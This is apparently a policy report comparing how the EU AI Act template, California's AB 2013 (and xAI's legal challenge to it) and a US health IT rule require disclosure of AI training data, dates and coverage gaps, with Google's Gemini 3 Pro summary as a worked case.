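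The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies must fill in. The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, but for models released before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement by the Commission's AI Office is due to start on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

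| Subject | What the company must provide |
| --- | --- |
| Dates | The month in which it last obtained data, whether training continues on newer data, and the first and last months of its own web crawling |
| Languages | A description of the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official ones |
| Regions and groups | National, regional or demographic features of the data, where this information is relevant and "readily available" |
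| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Sources | The names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of crawled web domains by amount of content |

The form also has a field for the geographical, linguistic and demographic characteristics of crawled pages. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring companies to disclose coverage gaps, but a company can complete every field without revealing one. Suppose two companies each train a model on 12 trillion tokens, one with 12 billion tokens of Yorùbá text and the other with 12 million. Both can list Yorùbá among their languages and tick the highest range for text, and the Commission explicitly doesn't require them to disclose the exact mix.

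The rules on sources also require more detail about large collections than small ones. A company has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. A general description is enough for smaller datasets. If a company uses 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens, far more than anyone is likely to have collected in a low-resource language. Companies can disclose even less about licensed data. A company that licensed the archives of twenty Nigerian newspapers would only have to disclose that it had licensed some text.

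The dates are also limited because they show when a company collected a page, not how old the page was. Cheng and colleagues found that web data released in 2023 can contain Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016.

The Commission mainly wanted to help copyright holders enforce their rights, but another of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model "assess the diversity of the data" and correct for gaps. To do that, the companies would need to know roughly how much text there is in each language or about each region.

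### What Google filed for Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, in the field for the latest collection date and adds that it may update models afterwards. It repeats this in the field for the crawling period but gives no starting month.

Google writes that its models work with "a breadth of languages" representative of the internet in general, including the EU's official ones. In the field for regional or demographic features, it lists types of media and post-training data. Google lists sectors such as education and government instead of the web domains the template requires.

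The Commission allows companies some flexibility on collection periods and regional features, but they must list domains, so that entry appears to fall short. The summary may also have been late. Companies must publish it by the time a model reaches the EU market. Gemini 3 Pro did so in November 2025, but Google's summary is marked version 1 and dated 2 July 2026.

The only specific fact in this summary about the model's limits is the January 2025 cutoff, which Google had already published elsewhere. Other companies may have filed fuller summaries.

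### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary has to address twelve topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law applies to systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

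Two of the disclosures California requires concern time: when the developer collected the data, including whether collection is continuing, and when it first used the data. Others include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. None is specifically about languages, countries or groups of people. The law sets no penalty of its own, but California could probably enforce it under its Unfair Competition Law.

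According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary describes the data for all its systems in broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. This summary may satisfy the law, but it doesn't help a user judge whether GPT-6 Astra knows about last spring's election.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

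xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime, and the appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Even so, legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that the court's reasoning could undermine other laws of this kind.

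### The US rule on predictive tools in health records

A US rule required more disclosure about data coverage, but it applied to predictive tools in health-record software, such as sepsis alerts. Since January 2025, companies selling certified versions of this software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool it includes. These include the population the tool is intended for, the data it learned from, its known limits and how the developer validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A hospital could use them to check whether a tool suited its own patients. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

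The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the federal agency responsible, proposed in December 2025 to remove the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of evidence that the requirement was clinically useful. ONC later scaled back the wider proposal, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but it kept the plan to remove this requirement. The final rule came out in October 2026, and the requirement ends on 28 December.

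### How the four kinds of disclosure compare

| | Time | Coverage | Level of detail | Shown to the user in the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' cutoff pages | One date per model, or two for Claude | Nothing, except Google's mention of "some domains" | A line per model | No |
| EU template | Latest collection date and crawling period | Languages, and regions where practicable | Descriptions and broad ranges | No |
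| AB 2013 | Collection period and first use | Sources and kinds of data | "High-level summary" | No |
| US health rule | Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Intended population and training data | 31 items per tool | No, but users can look it up in the software |

None of these rules requires an assistant to tell users about its training data when it answers them. A published cutoff date comes up in a conversation only if someone gives it to the model, as Anthropic does in Claude's system prompt. Companies that build on another developer's model can do the same, but only with information the developer has published. For example, a company using Gemini 3 Pro can tell the model that its data end in January 2025, but Google's summary gives the company no basis for adding a caveat about Nigerian health statistics.

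The health rule came closest to informing users directly, but one of ONC's reasons for ending the requirement was that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Few chatbot users are likely to read a summary on a developer's website either.

### Trade secrets and burden

xAI's main objection is that its choice of data is a trade secret. The company called AB 2013 a "roadmap" for competitors, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, and later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that it requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state also argues that the summaries help people compare systems and see where their biases and limitations might come from.

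Several outside groups support the state. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the law doesn't appear to place an undue burden on xAI. A group of AI researchers and two policy organisations told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). But a vague law is hard for a company to comply with. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

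The trade-secret argument is plausible for a list of sources, since finding good data is expensive and a rival could copy the list. It is much weaker for dates. xAI, for example, itself published the May 2026 cutoff for Grok 4.7 that appears in Temso's table. The share of text in each language falls in between, because it reveals something about a company's priorities but not where the company found the text.

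The Commission tried to protect trade secrets by varying the detail it requires. Companies must name large public datasets but can describe private ones in general terms, and small companies can list fewer domains. This makes coverage gaps harder to identify, because a dataset that a company licensed to fill a gap may never appear in the summary.

ONC objected mainly that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and anti-discrimination rules. The US health department expects the final rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the rule's changes, so it doesn't show how much it cost to provide the information on predictive tools.

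A large majority of public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the intended readers were hospital staff who choose and monitor such tools, not clinicians at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, and advises hospitals to demand the same 31 items in their contracts. A large hospital may be able to get those terms, but a small clinic has less bargaining power.

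For chatbots, both objections would be much weaker if developers published test results instead of details about their data. Afolabi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored high on African politics and low on official statistics. A company building on the model can use those scores to decide when to add a caveat, without learning anything about Anthropic's sources. Such tests needn't cost much, as Jia's study showed. Developers might choose tests on which their models do well, so a regulator would have to specify the subjects and regions. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires test results.
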